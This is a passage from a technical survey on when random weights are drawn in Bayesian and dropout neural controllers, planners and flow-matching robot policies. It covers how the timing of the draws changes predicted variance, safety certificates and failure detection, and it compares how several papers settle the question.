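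The same thing could happen to a controller with memory. If its weight distribution is a list of separately trained recurrent networks, redrawing at every step might make it fail even though each network works well alone, because one network could misread the memory left by another. This does not happen in the one-weight machine because it has no memory.

### Ensemble members in a planner

The planner PETS, whose controllers Wicker and colleagues later certified and retrained, uses an ensemble of five networks as its plant model. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the data and predicts a distribution over next states. To choose an action, PETS generates many action sequences, simulates each with 20 particles (simulated copies of the system), carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new state (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018,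 *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*).

A network predicts each particle's next state. The TS1 scheme assigns each particle one of the five networks at random at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network throughout.

Chua and colleagues distinguish TS1 from TS∞ because they assume that the true dynamics don't change over time, and only TS∞ respects this assumption. TS∞ also lets the planner distinguish randomness in the system from disagreement between the networks, because particles that share a network spread out due to that randomness. Under TS1, a particle has used several networks by the end of the plan, so the planner can't make this distinction. However, TS1 keeps disagreements between networks from compounding, which makes the particles less likely to split into separate groups.

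The two schemes can produce very different predicted spreads. For example, if the networks' predictions differ only by a constant drift, the particles are five times as spread out after 25 steps under TS∞ as under TS1.

In experiments on four simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a half-cheetah run, Chua and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than how the planner propagated uncertainty. They describe the improvements from better propagation as minor but don't quantify the gap between TS1 and TS∞.

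The choice of scheme should have only a small effect on reward. PETS replans at every step, so it corrects prediction errors before they build up over a whole plan. It also ranks action sequences by their average reward. In the drift example, TS1 and TS∞ predict the same average position, so a reward proportional to position would have the same average under both. But the probability of hitting a wall depends on the spread of positions, so a small difference in reward is weak evidence of a small difference in safety.

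### Fixed masks with resampled states

PILCO trains a controller by predicting the consequences of its actions with a Gaussian process. It treats the model's errors at successive steps as unrelated, and therefore underestimates how uncertain later states are. *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen) replaced the Gaussian process with a dropout network. The resulting method, Deep PILCO, samples one dropout mask for each particle and keeps it for the whole simulated run.

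However, Deep PILCO also fits a Gaussian to all the particles after every step and replaces their states with new samples from it. Each particle keeps its mask but receives a state unrelated to what that mask did earlier, which removes most of the intended benefit of fixing the masks.

The machine that moves one step left or right shows the effect. With the weight fixed for the episode, it is always 10 from the centre after ten steps. Now simulate many such machines and resample their positions from a fitted Gaussian after every step. Each position is then independent of the weight that acts on it next, so every step adds 1 to the variance. After ten steps the typical distance is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, the same as under per-step sampling. (With few particles some correlation survives, because the same small set of masks acts at every step. Deep PILCO uses ten particles when it trains the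 controller.)

Gal and colleagues tested Deep PILCO on swinging up a pendulum attached to a cart. With resampling, the final cost was 0.3, compared with 0.4 for PILCO. Without resampling, each particle followed one mask throughout, and even after a hundred rounds of training the controller swung the pendulum up, held it for half a second and then lost it.

The trajectories simulated without resampling matched those of the actual system, but half swung clockwise and half anticlockwise, and the optimiser got stuck on a controller that allowed this. Resampling from a Gaussian fitted to the two groups puts most particles between them, where the cost function is high, so it penalises controllers that let the trajectories split. The experiment shows that a less accurate simulation can be easier to train in. It doesn't isolate the effect of the timing of the draws, because resampling changes the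 shape of the state distribution as well as the correlation between steps.

### A pool of masks for each episode

*Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme between per-episode and per-step sampling. Its planner, DPETS, draws a pool of five dropout masks at the start of each episode. Each time it plans an action, it assigns each particle a mask from this pool, and the particle keeps that mask for the whole plan.

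A controller could use a pool in the same way, picking one of its five stored draws at random at each step. For the one-weight machine, this gives results between those of the other schemes.

| Task | One draw per episode | Pool of five draws | New draw at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge the obstacle | 1 | 0.387 | 0.109 |
| Stay in the corridor | 0 | 0.673 | 0.976 |

If the pool contains four +1s and one −1, the machine drifts right for the whole episode, which helps it past the obstacle but also pushes it towards the wall. Once the pool is fixed, the state is a Markov process again, so an analyst can run the backward recursion for each possible pool and average the results.

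Huang and colleagues compared the pool with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, which draws masks without this restriction. The table shows the best returns, averaged over three training runs, with their standard deviations.

| Task | Pool of masks | Ordinary dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 179 ± 1 | 177 ± 2 |
| Pushing arm | −63 ± 7 | −85 ± 8 |
| Half-cheetah | 25,094 ± 14,872 | 7,262 ± 370 |
| Hopper | 3,428 ± 252 | 1,968 ± 325 |
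| Ant | 8,420 ± 554 | 930 ± 5 |
| Walker | 4,151 ± 242 | 3,418 ± 254 |

The pool also did better in all six tasks when the researchers added noise to the observed states. The ant result is far too large to be due to chance, but the half-cheetah result is uncertain because the three runs differed so much.

This is good evidence for the pool as a whole, but the comparison changes more than when masks are drawn. A planner with a pool uses only five masks in an episode, and the networks then train on those same five masks, so they may predict better with masks they have been trained on. A third version that draws five new masks at every step would separate these explanations.

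### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the real system, is still divided on this choice. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of 100 plant models and keeps one of them for each simulated run, because its objective averages over plants that each stay the same. The paper notes that many earlier methods pick a new model at every step. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents both objectives and concentrates on the one that redraws the model at every step.

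Neither paper tests its choice by switching to the other scheme and changing nothing else, and comparing the two papers' scores doesn't show which scheme is better. On the 12 robot data sets that both use, Lin and colleagues average 84.0 and Ni and colleagues 80.1. But the whole difference comes from one data set, of a hopping robot, on which Lin and colleagues score 108.5 and Ni and colleagues 54.2. Ni and colleagues raised their score there to 105.8 by penalising actions for which the models' predictions differ, without changing when they draw the model. So caution about unfamiliar actions probably explains the gap.

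Memory should help a controller when its plant model stays the same for a whole run. Ni and colleagues also compared controllers that see the whole history with controllers that see only the present state. Memory raised the average score from 75.8 to 80.1 on those 12 data sets, from 36.4 to 42.2 on a robot hand and from 1.3 to 43.2 in mazes, but lowered it from 66.8 to 64.7 on another set of running and hopping tasks. Memory can help for other reasons too, especially in a maze, so these results only partly confirm the theory.

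Lin and colleagues' method gives more weight to models that agree with its current estimate of future rewards. On the half-cheetah tasks, the weights became so uneven that the ten models counted for only 1.3 to 2.0 equally weighted ones. These figures suggest that the timing of the draws hardly matters on those tasks, since redrawing changes little if nearly every draw returns the same model. On the hopper tasks, the effective number was 3.3 to 7.5, which leaves more room for the two schemes to differ.

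### Reusing masks in the learning update

Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, put dropout in the controller itself. Their method, consistent dropout, draws a new mask at every step, although its name might suggest that the controller keeps one mask for an episode.

A policy-gradient method runs the controller, records its actions, and then adjusts the weights to make the successful actions more likely. This adjustment requires computing the probability the controller gave each action. If the program draws a new dropout mask for this computation, an action that was likely under the original mask may have a probability near zero, and the resulting update can be enormous. Hausknecht and Wagener keep acting and learning consistent by storing the mask with each recorded action and applying it again during the update.

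Reusing the recorded dropout masks for the update works much better than drawing new ones. On the half-cheetah with a dropout rate of 0.1, PPO reached 61 per cent of its no-dropout score with new masks and 95 per cent with the recorded ones. For A2C, a simpler algorithm, the figures were 0 and 77 per cent. But both versions draw new masks at every step while the controller is acting, so the improvement doesn't show whether the controller should keep a mask for longer.

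Their derivation depends on when the mask is sampled. Since each mask affects only one action, the expected future reward after that action doesn't depend on the mask. If the controller kept one mask for the whole episode, that mask would also affect all later actions, and estimates of future reward would have to account for it.

### From random simulators to random controllers

Most of these experiments turn off the randomness before testing the controllers. Wellmer and Kwok's controllers play the actual game with fixed weights and without dropout in the recurrent network, so their scores measure how well each kind of random simulator trains controllers. A simulator with per-step masks could produce the best controllers even if a controller that redrew its own weights at every step would be dangerous.

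A few researchers have trained controllers with random masks. In *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application*, a 2021 paper on a successor to PILCO, the controller randomly drops weights each time it computes an action. Gamboa Higuera, Meger and Dudek (2018) use both schemes in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Probabilistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They fix one controller mask per particle during simulated training, but draw a new mask at every step on the real system, which they found useful for exploration.

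Gamboa Higuera and colleagues therefore estimate the cost in simulation under a different scheme from the one the robot runs. Resampling the particles from a Gaussian, as Deep PILCO does, reduces the mismatch because it breaks the link between a particle's mask and its state. Without resampling, a car controller designed this way could avoid every obstacle in simulation and then hit most of them in reality.

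Average reward is also a poor guide to the probability of finishing safely. In *Doom* the score is the number of steps survived, so a mean of 933 implies only that at most 44 per cent of episodes reached the 2,100-step limit. For the controller trained with one mask per episode, the maximum is 37 per cent. The controller with the lower mean could still survive to the end more often.

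## Robot policies that take many internal steps to produce one action

The controllers in the previous sections compute an action with one pass through a network, or by combining several separate passes. Many recent robot policies instead run the network ten or more times for a single decision, feeding the result of each pass into the next. The weights could therefore also be redrawn between passes within one decision.

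### From noise to a sequence of actions

A flow-matching policy plans $H$ actions at once. It starts from a vector $x_0$ of Gaussian noise, long enough to hold all $H$ actions, and moves it in $T$ small steps:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{1}{T}\, u_w(x_i, t_i), \qquad t_i = \frac{i}{T} .$$

Here $x_i$ is an unfinished action sequence, not the state of the robot, and $u_w$ is a network with weights $w$ that outputs a velocity. In training, the network receives points on straight lines between random noise and recorded actions, and learns to predict each line's direction. It also receives an encoding of the camera images, the robot's joint positions and often a written instruction. This encoding stays fixed during all $T$ steps. The end point $x_T$ is the finished action sequence. The robot carries out its first $h$ actions, then takes new observations and generates a new sequence from new noise.

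The recursion is Euler's method for solving the differential equation $dx/dt = u_w(x, t)$, so each of the $T$ steps is a solver step. A larger $T$ makes the solution more accurate and ideally changes nothing else.

Most of these policies have fixed weights and get their randomness from the starting noise $x_0$. *Look Where It Matters* (2026), for example, generates several sequences that differ only in $x_0$ and measures how far they disagree. This disagreement doesn't show how much the actions depend on uncertain weights. To measure that, an analyst has to keep the noise fixed and vary the weights.

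### New weights at every solver step

Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, developed a way to do this for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it over many steps. They put a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights of the network's last layer. At every step they integrate these weights out, which gives a mean and a variance for the network's prediction, and draw a new prediction from the resulting distribution. For a flow-matching policy, the variance of each coordinate then follows

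$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{i+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \frac{2}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, u_i) + \frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_i) .$$

Kou and colleagues estimate the covariance term by evaluating the trained network at randomly drawn values of $x_i$, so it captures only how the velocity changes with position, not which weights produced $x_i$. In an appendix, they state that predictions at different steps are independent. This is per-step sampling, with solver steps in place of control steps.

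If one network generates the whole sequence, the independence assumption is wrong. Weights that push $x_i$ too far to the right at one step will often do so again at the next.

### Adding variances or adding amplitudes

Suppose $x$ is a single number and the weights add a constant error $\delta$, with mean 0 and variance 1, to the velocity. Each solver step then adds an error of $\delta/T$ to the result.

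If every step has its own independent error $\delta_i$, the variances add. Each of the $T$ variances is $1/T^2$, so the total is $1/T$. If all steps share one error $\delta$, the amplitudes add instead, giving $T \times \delta/T = \delta$, which has variance 1 for any $T$.

In a real network, an early error also changes the later velocities. The simplest case is $u = x + \delta$, where each step multiplies the existing error by $a = 1 + 1/T$. The variance of the result is

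$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} a^k\right)^{2} \text{ for one draw,} \qquad \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} a^{2k} \;\text{ for fresh draws.}$$

| Error in the velocity | Weights | $T = 10$ | $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One draw | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | New draw at every solver step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Growing with $x$ | One draw | 2.54 | 2.91 |
| Growing with $x$ | New draw at every solver step | 0.273 | 0.031 |

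The rise from 2.54 to 2.91 occurs only because Euler's method is approaching the exact answer, 2.95. If the weights are redrawn at each solver step, taking ten times as many steps cuts the variance to about a tenth, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the weights.

### The two theorems

Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, prove that this happens generally and call it variance collapse. They assume that

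- the velocity at the trained weights changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in $x$,
- the variance that the weights cause in the velocity, summed over all coordinates, never exceeds some $\sigma^2$ that doesn't depend on $T$, and
- the starting noise $x_0$ is given.

Let $V_T$ be the variance of the finished action sequence, summed over its coordinates. Their first theorem says that BayesDiff's recursion gives

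$$V_T \le \frac{e^{2L}\sigma^2}{T} .$$

Each step multiplies the existing variance by at most $(1 + L/T)^2$ and adds at most $\sigma^2/T^2$. Over $T$ steps, the multiplications compound to a factor of at most $e^{2L}$, and the additions sum to at most $\sigma^2/T$ before that growth.

The second theorem covers a linearised recursion in which one weight draw lasts for all $T$ steps. Under the same assumptions it gives

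$$V_T \le e^{2L}\sigma^2 .$$

Here each step contributes an error of size at most $e^L\sigma/T$. In the worst case all $T$ errors point the same way and add up to $e^L\sigma$, and squaring this sum gives the bound. For the growing error in the table, $L = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the bounds are 0.74 and 0.074 for fresh draws and 7.4 for one draw.

The variance can be small even if its upper bound doesn't shrink. If the same weights push right during the first half of the steps and left during the second, the errors cancel and the variance with one draw is 0, below the $1/T$ of fresh draws. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can still make the one-draw variance much less than $T$ times the variance with fresh draws. In the linearised model, it can't be more than $T$ times as large.

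The method that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues propose, Coherent Moment Propagation or CoMP, also tracks the covariance $C_i$ between the unfinished sequence and the weights. For the constant error its recursion is

$$C_{i+1} = C_i + \frac{1}{T}, \qquad V_{i+1} = V_i + \frac{2}{T}\, C_i + \frac{1}{T^2} ,$$

which gives $C_i = i/T$ and $V_i = (i/T)^2$, so $V_T = 1$. Setting $C_i$ to zero gives $V_T = 1/T$ again. This is the familiar remedy of adding the weights to the state, and it is affordable here because the method keeps only means and covariances instead of a grid. One version, CoMP-EKF, uses the network's derivatives. The other, CoMP-UKF, pushes a set of test points through the network, which also captures some of its curvature.

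Collapse is harder to notice in diffusion models that add random noise at every step. Each step's noise scales as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the total noise variance doesn't vanish as $T$ grows. The reported variance therefore levels off at a positive value even as the part due to the weights disappears.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, start from the right definition, with one weight draw for the whole process, but then drop the covariance between state and weights. They argue that it becomes negligible as the weight distribution narrows, but by their derivation it shrinks at the same rate as the term they keep. In the constant-error example, the dropped term at step $i$ is $2i$ times as large as the kept one. They also report a numerical check in which the covariance was insignificant. That could be true of their small networks if weights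 that cause errors at one noise level hardly matter at another, but the check is not a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

### How much variance the estimators recover

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues first tested a small flow-matching model with two-dimensional outputs and $T = 100$. For reference, they generated 4,000 outputs from the same starting noise, each with one weight draw throughout. BayesDiff gave 1/46 of the reference variance. Partial cancellation would produce a factor of 46 instead of 100. Both versions of CoMP came within 1 per cent of the reference variance. BayesDiff's variance halved with each doubling of $T$ between 10 and 400.

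They then trained policies for three simulated robot-arm tasks from the robomimic benchmark, with $T = 50$. On 150 situations per task, BayesDiff recovered between 6 and 23 per cent of the reference variance, while CoMP was within 0.2 per cent of it. BayesDiff also misjudged the correlations between errors in different actions of a sequence. These correlations matter because a robot carries out the actions one after another, so correlated errors build up.

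The reference uses the same weight distribution as the estimators, so these results show that CoMP carries the distribution correctly through the solver, but not that the distribution reflects the robot's real errors. Another experiment suggests that the distribution can miss important errors, because every estimator gave nearly the same uncertainty when the researchers made the written instructions vaguer. All but one responded to the vaguer wording after the researchers widened the network's last layer with features that summarise the images and the instruction.

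### Small gains in detecting failures

In practice, a robot can use such an estimate to raise an alarm before a task fails. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues set each estimator's alarm threshold using 20 successful runs per task. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing gives 0.5. The second benchmark, LIBERO-90, uses π0.5, a large policy that follows written instructions.

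| Estimator | robomimic, original last layer | robomimic, widened | LIBERO-90, original last layer | LIBERO-90, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| CoMP-EKF | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| CoMP-UKF | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Best other single-policy method | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.741 |

On robomimic, CoMP-UKF's lead over BayesDiff shrinks from 0.118 to 0.033 when both use the widened layer, and another method does slightly better than both. Comparing two separately trained policies does better still, at 0.831. On LIBERO-90, CoMP-UKF leads BayesDiff by at least 0.13.

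The gains are much smaller than the errors in variance because each estimator's alarm threshold comes from its own scores. If BayesDiff's variance were 46 times too small in every situation, it would raise the same alarms as a correct estimate. It can do worse only because its error varies between situations, which changes their ranking by uncertainty. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues checked this ranking with the ten most and ten least uncertain situations for each robomimic task. BayesDiff placed at most 40 per cent of them in the right group, compared with 77 to 93 per cent for CoMP.

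Better propagation of variance probably doesn't explain the whole LIBERO-90 result. CoMP-UKF approximates drawing many sets of last-layer weights and running each through the solver. With about the same amount of computation, 141 such draws reached 0.763, compared with 0.794 for CoMP-UKF. Sampling error may account for some of this gap. CoMP-EKF matched the reference variance as closely as CoMP-UKF on robomimic, but it was clearly worse at detecting failures on LIBERO-90.

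The number of solver steps had a clearer effect when the researchers used the estimators to choose extra training demonstrations. With the widened layer, choosing demonstrations with BayesDiff gave task success 2.7 percentage points higher than random choice at 10 solver steps, but 2.9 points lower at 50. CoMP-UKF's advantage stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 points. The standard deviations across five trained policies are 2 to 4 points, so the difference at 10 steps could easily be chance.

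### From variance to a claim about safety

Both theorems describe the variance of one action sequence, for one observation and one sample of starting noise. They include no plant, goal region or unsafe states, so neither gives a reach-avoid probability.

A variance can support a limited probability claim through Chebyshev's inequality. A commanded movement with variance $V$ differs from its mean by $d$ or more with probability at most $V/d^2$. If $V$ is 0.04 square centimetres, the probability of a difference of a centimetre or more is at most 4 per cent. If the variance estimate were 46 times too small, the calculated bound would be about 0.09 per cent, and the true probability could exceed it.

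Even the correct figure covers only one decision, because CoMP resets the covariance between actions and weights to zero each time the robot replans. It accounts for correlation between errors within an action sequence but not between sequences, so it does not capture how errors from successive decisions build up if the weights stay the same for the whole episode.

The robots in these tests also didn't act on randomly sampled weights. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues recorded the runs with the trained weights and used the weight distribution only to score them. Similarly, the driving controller of Michelmore and colleagues used random draws only to measure confidence. The probability that such a policy succeeds is taken over its starting noise and its surroundings. *LM-X* (2026) describes a flow-matching policy that outputs its own variance, and states that this output does not certify safety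 in unfamiliar situations.

### The same scaling in a control loop

The scaling argument also applies to a controller that draws new weights at every control step. Suppose that it acts for a fixed time $\tau$, with an interval $\Delta$ between control steps, and that a weight draw changes the plant's velocity by an error with variance $s^2$. Each draw moves the plant by $\Delta$ times its error, and there are $\tau/\Delta$ draws, so

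$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\tau}{\Delta} \cdot \Delta^2 s^2 = \tau \Delta s^2 \;\text{ for fresh draws,} \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \tau^2 s^2 \;\text{ for one draw.}$$

As the control rate rises, the randomness from fresh draws fades, as it did for the car that had to dodge an obstacle.

This smaller variance is correct for a controller that actually redraws its weights, but wrong when the calculation redraws something that stays fixed in reality, such as a learned model of the plant. If an engineer replaces a model that takes 10 steps per second with one that takes 100, and the uncertainty about the velocity stays the same, per-step sampling cuts the predicted variance due to that uncertainty to a tenth. A certificate for staying inside a corridor could then improve without any new data about the plant.

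The control-loop result needs several conditions:

- The draws must be independent, and each must last for only one control interval.
- The effect of an action has to shrink in proportion to the time it lasts. A controller that fires a fixed impulse at every step doesn't qualify.
- The plant's response must not change too abruptly with the state or the action. The theorem of Jia and colleagues for whole trajectories also requires one limit on how steeply the action can change with the state, valid for every random draw. Gaussian weights generally violate this because they can be arbitrarily large, while weights confined to a box satisfy it for the usual networks.
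- For individual trajectories to converge, and not just the distribution of states, the actions must not affect the size of the plant's noise.

Under the conditions of the theorem, the largest gap between the actual trajectory and the averaged one shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the control interval. If the plant has no noise, the reach-avoid probability tends to 0 or 1 as the interval shrinks, depending on whether the averaged trajectory succeeds. This may not hold if the averaged trajectory only just touches the edge of the goal or the safe region.

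A system's behaviour at very low and very high switching rates doesn't always predict its behaviour at rates in between. *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (2013) studies systems that switch at random between sets of linear equations. As the switching rate increases, some of these systems alternate several times between settling down and growing without limit.

### Four moments at which to draw weights

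A flow-matching policy with random weights could draw them at any of four moments. On the robomimic tasks, an episode lasts at most 400 control steps, the robot executes 8 actions from each sequence, and the solver takes 50 steps per sequence. For π0.5 on LIBERO-90, the limit is also 400 control steps, but the robot executes 5 actions from each sequence and the solver takes 10 steps per sequence.

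The last column of the table gives the guarantee for a robomimic episode if every draw has to come from a safe weight set, assuming that set contains 99.9 per cent of the weight distribution.

| New weights for every | Draws per episode, robomimic | Draws per episode, π0.5 | Guaranteed probability of safety, robomimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Action sequence | 50 | 80 | 0.951 |
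| Control step | 400 | 400 | 0.670 |
| Solver step | 2,500 | 800 | 0.082 |

"Weights sampled at every step" could describe any of the last three rows. It could even mean one draw per action sequence, because Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues use "policy step" for a whole decision when they measure how early an alarm comes. They also use $t$ for both the solver's internal time and the decision number, in different parts of the paper.

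Drawing weights at every control step also requires changing the policy to replan after each action, since the network doesn't run at every control step. On robomimic, this would mean 400 action sequences and 20,000 solver steps per episode. Drawing weights for each action sequence would then be the same as drawing them at each control step. If a policy varies the number of actions it executes before replanning, the number of draws per episode isn't fixed in advance.

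Unlike the other schemes, drawing weights at every solver step lets many networks contribute to one action sequence, and perhaps none of them would have produced it alone. A safe weight set for this scheme must remain safe when the weights change between solver steps, so a proof that considers each network only on its own isn't enough.

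## What papers say about when the weights are drawn

Some authors state in a single sentence when the program draws the weights, while others specify it only in a definition or a line of a proof.

### Five ways to settle it

Five papers on Bayesian networks in a control loop have come up repeatedly so far, and they settle the question in different ways.

Wicker and colleagues state in a remark in their 2023 paper that the plant model gets new weights at every time step. In their 2021 paper, readers have to infer this from the definitions.

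Lechner and colleagues imply per-step sampling through their definition of the controller and a time index in a proof. They also write "each sampled weight vector" in their problem statement, which suggests more than one draw.

Zeng and colleagues treat when to draw the weights as a problem they must solve before they can define safety. Because the output of a Bayesian network is random, they write that they "must clarify how to apply it" to the plant, which they do in two formal definitions.

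Michelmore and colleagues mostly avoid the question of when to draw the weights. Their car takes the most likely class, and they use random draws only to measure confidence in a single decision, which doesn't require choosing between per-episode and per-step sampling.

### Choosing more papers

To qualify for this sample, a paper had to offer a safety guarantee or estimate for a learned controller, planner or plant model with a distribution over its weights. Gaussian processes also count, because sampling a function from one is analogous to drawing weights. Keyword searches aimed mainly at 2025 and 2026 found seven qualifying papers, and *PAC-Bayes Control* from 2018 is the eighth.

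Three papers on single predictions also meet the rule: *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) and *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024). This brings the total to 16 papers, 13 of which concern systems that run for more than one step.

The rule excludes work that measures only reward or cost, such as that of Depeweg and colleagues. It also excludes planners without a probability of safety, such as the one in *Dropout MPC* (Syntakas and Vlachos, 2024).

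This was not a systematic review, and the sample leaves out papers whose sampling scheme remained unclear. It can therefore show how authors indicate when the weights are drawn, but not how many papers leave this unclear.

### Drawing one controller and deploying it

Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement in the sample. In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, they write that an engineer samples a single controller at deployment and uses it to generate every action. They say they don't average the actions of all possible controllers because that would take too much computation and engineers typically deploy one controller anyway.

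Their theorem fits this use better than the PAC-Bayes bound of Majumdar and colleagues, which limits the average cost over all draws. Let $C(w)$ be the true expected cost of an episode with weights $w$, and $\hat C(w)$ the average cost over $S$ recorded sequences of plant noise. If no episode can cost more than $B$, then in slightly changed notation

$$C(w) \;\le\; \hat C(w) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right) + \frac{\lambda B^2}{8S},$$

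where $p_0$ is the prior, $p$ is the distribution from which the engineer draws, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The bound concerns the particular $w$ that came up. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded noise and the draw together, so an unlucky draw is part of the stated risk.

For example, take $B = 1$, 1,000 recorded sequences, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 155$. If the drawn weights are 20 times as likely under $p$ as under the prior, the true cost is at most 0.058 above the recorded average.

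These controllers also keep the loop stable for every choice of weights. That result assumes the weights stay fixed during a run, and switching between two stabilising controllers can make a system unstable. An engineer who redrew the weights at every step would therefore lose the stability guarantee as well as the cost bound.

### Plants with one true set of dynamics

Four of the recent papers put the distribution on a model of the plant and assume that the plant never changes. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) writes the unknown dynamics as $f_\theta$ with one true value of $\theta$. Its safety filter needs two sets of estimates to contain the true values, one for stored energy and one for the direction in which the state moves. If the sets miss those values with probabilities of at most 0.02 and 0.03, the system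 is safe with probability at least 0.95. This probability describes the engineer's uncertainty about the plant, and no new $\theta$ is drawn while the system runs.

The word "jointly" can be a sign of the same assumption. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses error bounds on the learned dynamics that hold jointly with probability $1-\delta$, and then follows a trajectory under a single function that satisfies those bounds. The analyst accepts the risk $\delta$ once, however long the trajectory is. If the plant drew a new function at every step, the analyst would have to accept a further risk with each draw.

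In other cases the method makes sense only if the plant stays the same. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws whole dynamics functions, simulates each one, and discards those that later observations contradict. If the function were redrawn independently at each step, an observation at one step would give no reason to discard a function at the next. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a controller that explores until a cautious plan and a confident plan score nearly the same on the control objective. It can stop exploring only because the parameters it has learned will not change.

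*BC-MPPI* (2025) draws no weights during operation. It uses only the mean and variance of a Bayesian network's predictions, which it calls a "static artefact" and which engineers can test like ordinary software. But a mean and a variance for each state don't show whether errors at successive states tend to go in the same direction, so calculating a probability for a whole trajectory requires a further assumption.

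### A mask for each trajectory

Even a plain statement about when the weights are drawn can mislead. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for a small car and a fixed-wing aircraft. The planner samples many possible plans, simulates them, and computes an upper bound on the probability of a collision within the planning horizon. Dropout networks estimate the remaining cost at the end of each simulated trajectory, and the planner applies "a different dropout mask for each trajectory".

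As defined, the collision bound ranges over sampled plans and plant noise, not over dropout masks held for a whole episode. Whether a plan violates the safety constraint depends on the simulated states and on the actions and sensor readings that the vehicle has already recorded. None of these comes from a dropout network during the simulation. The masks affect a separate bound on the remaining cost.

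The timing makes no difference even for that cost bound. Each network runs only once per simulated trajectory, at its end, so drawing one mask per trajectory is the same as drawing one per call. The sensor network predicts the final reading directly because Polevoy and colleagues found that predicting one reading after another let errors accumulate.

The vehicle also flies the mean plan rather than a randomly sampled one, so the researchers shrink the spread of the sampled plans in a final round of optimisation to bring the bound closer to what the vehicle does. They state that the bound covers one planning horizon, not the whole flight.

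### The comparison

The fourth column of the table gives one place where each paper settles the timing, though the paper may also do so elsewhere.

| Paper | What is random | Time of the draw | Where the paper settles it | What the probability ranges over | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues | Controller | No single draw acts; the car takes the most likely class | Plain statement | Simulated drives; for confidence, weights at one image | Counting safe runs |
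| Lechner and colleagues | Controller | Every step, but any schedule within the box is safe | Definition and proof | Nothing, since safety is certain | Invariant |
| Zeng and colleagues | Controller | Continuous path within a set | Definition | Nothing; 0.95 is the size of the weight set | Barrier certificate |
| Wicker and colleagues (2021) | Plant model | Every step | Definition | New weights and noise at each step | Backward recursion |
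| Wicker and colleagues (2023) | Plant model | Every step | Plain statement | New weights and noise at each step | Backward recursion |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Controller | Once per episode | Definition | Training environments, for a bound on the average failure rate | PAC-Bayes bound |
| Boroujeni and colleagues | Controller | Once, at deployment | Plain statement | Recorded noise and the draw | PAC-Bayes bound |
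| Polevoy and colleagues | Cost and sensor networks in a planner | Once per simulated trajectory | Plain statement | Sampled plans and plant noise, not masks | Bound from sampled plans |
| Leung and Paré | Plant model | One true plant throughout | Definition | Posterior over plants | Barrier function |
| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | Plant model | One true plant throughout | Proof | Whether all error bounds hold | Joint error bounds |
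| *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* | Plant model | One function per simulated run | Plain statement | Whether the computed set contains the true trajectory | Simulating sampled functions |
| *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* | Plant model | One true plant throughout | Definition | Safety of the true plant at all times | Cautious predictive control |
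| *BC-MPPI* | Network for safety constraints | No draw; mean and variance only | Plain statement | Predicted constraint values | Weighting sampled trajectories |

Seven of the 13 papers keep one draw, or assume one true plant, for a whole real or simulated run. Two redraw at every step, two prove safety for any permitted choice of weights within a set, and two use a summary of the distribution instead of single draws. At least six state the timing in plain words. For the other seven, the table's entries are based on a definition or a proof.

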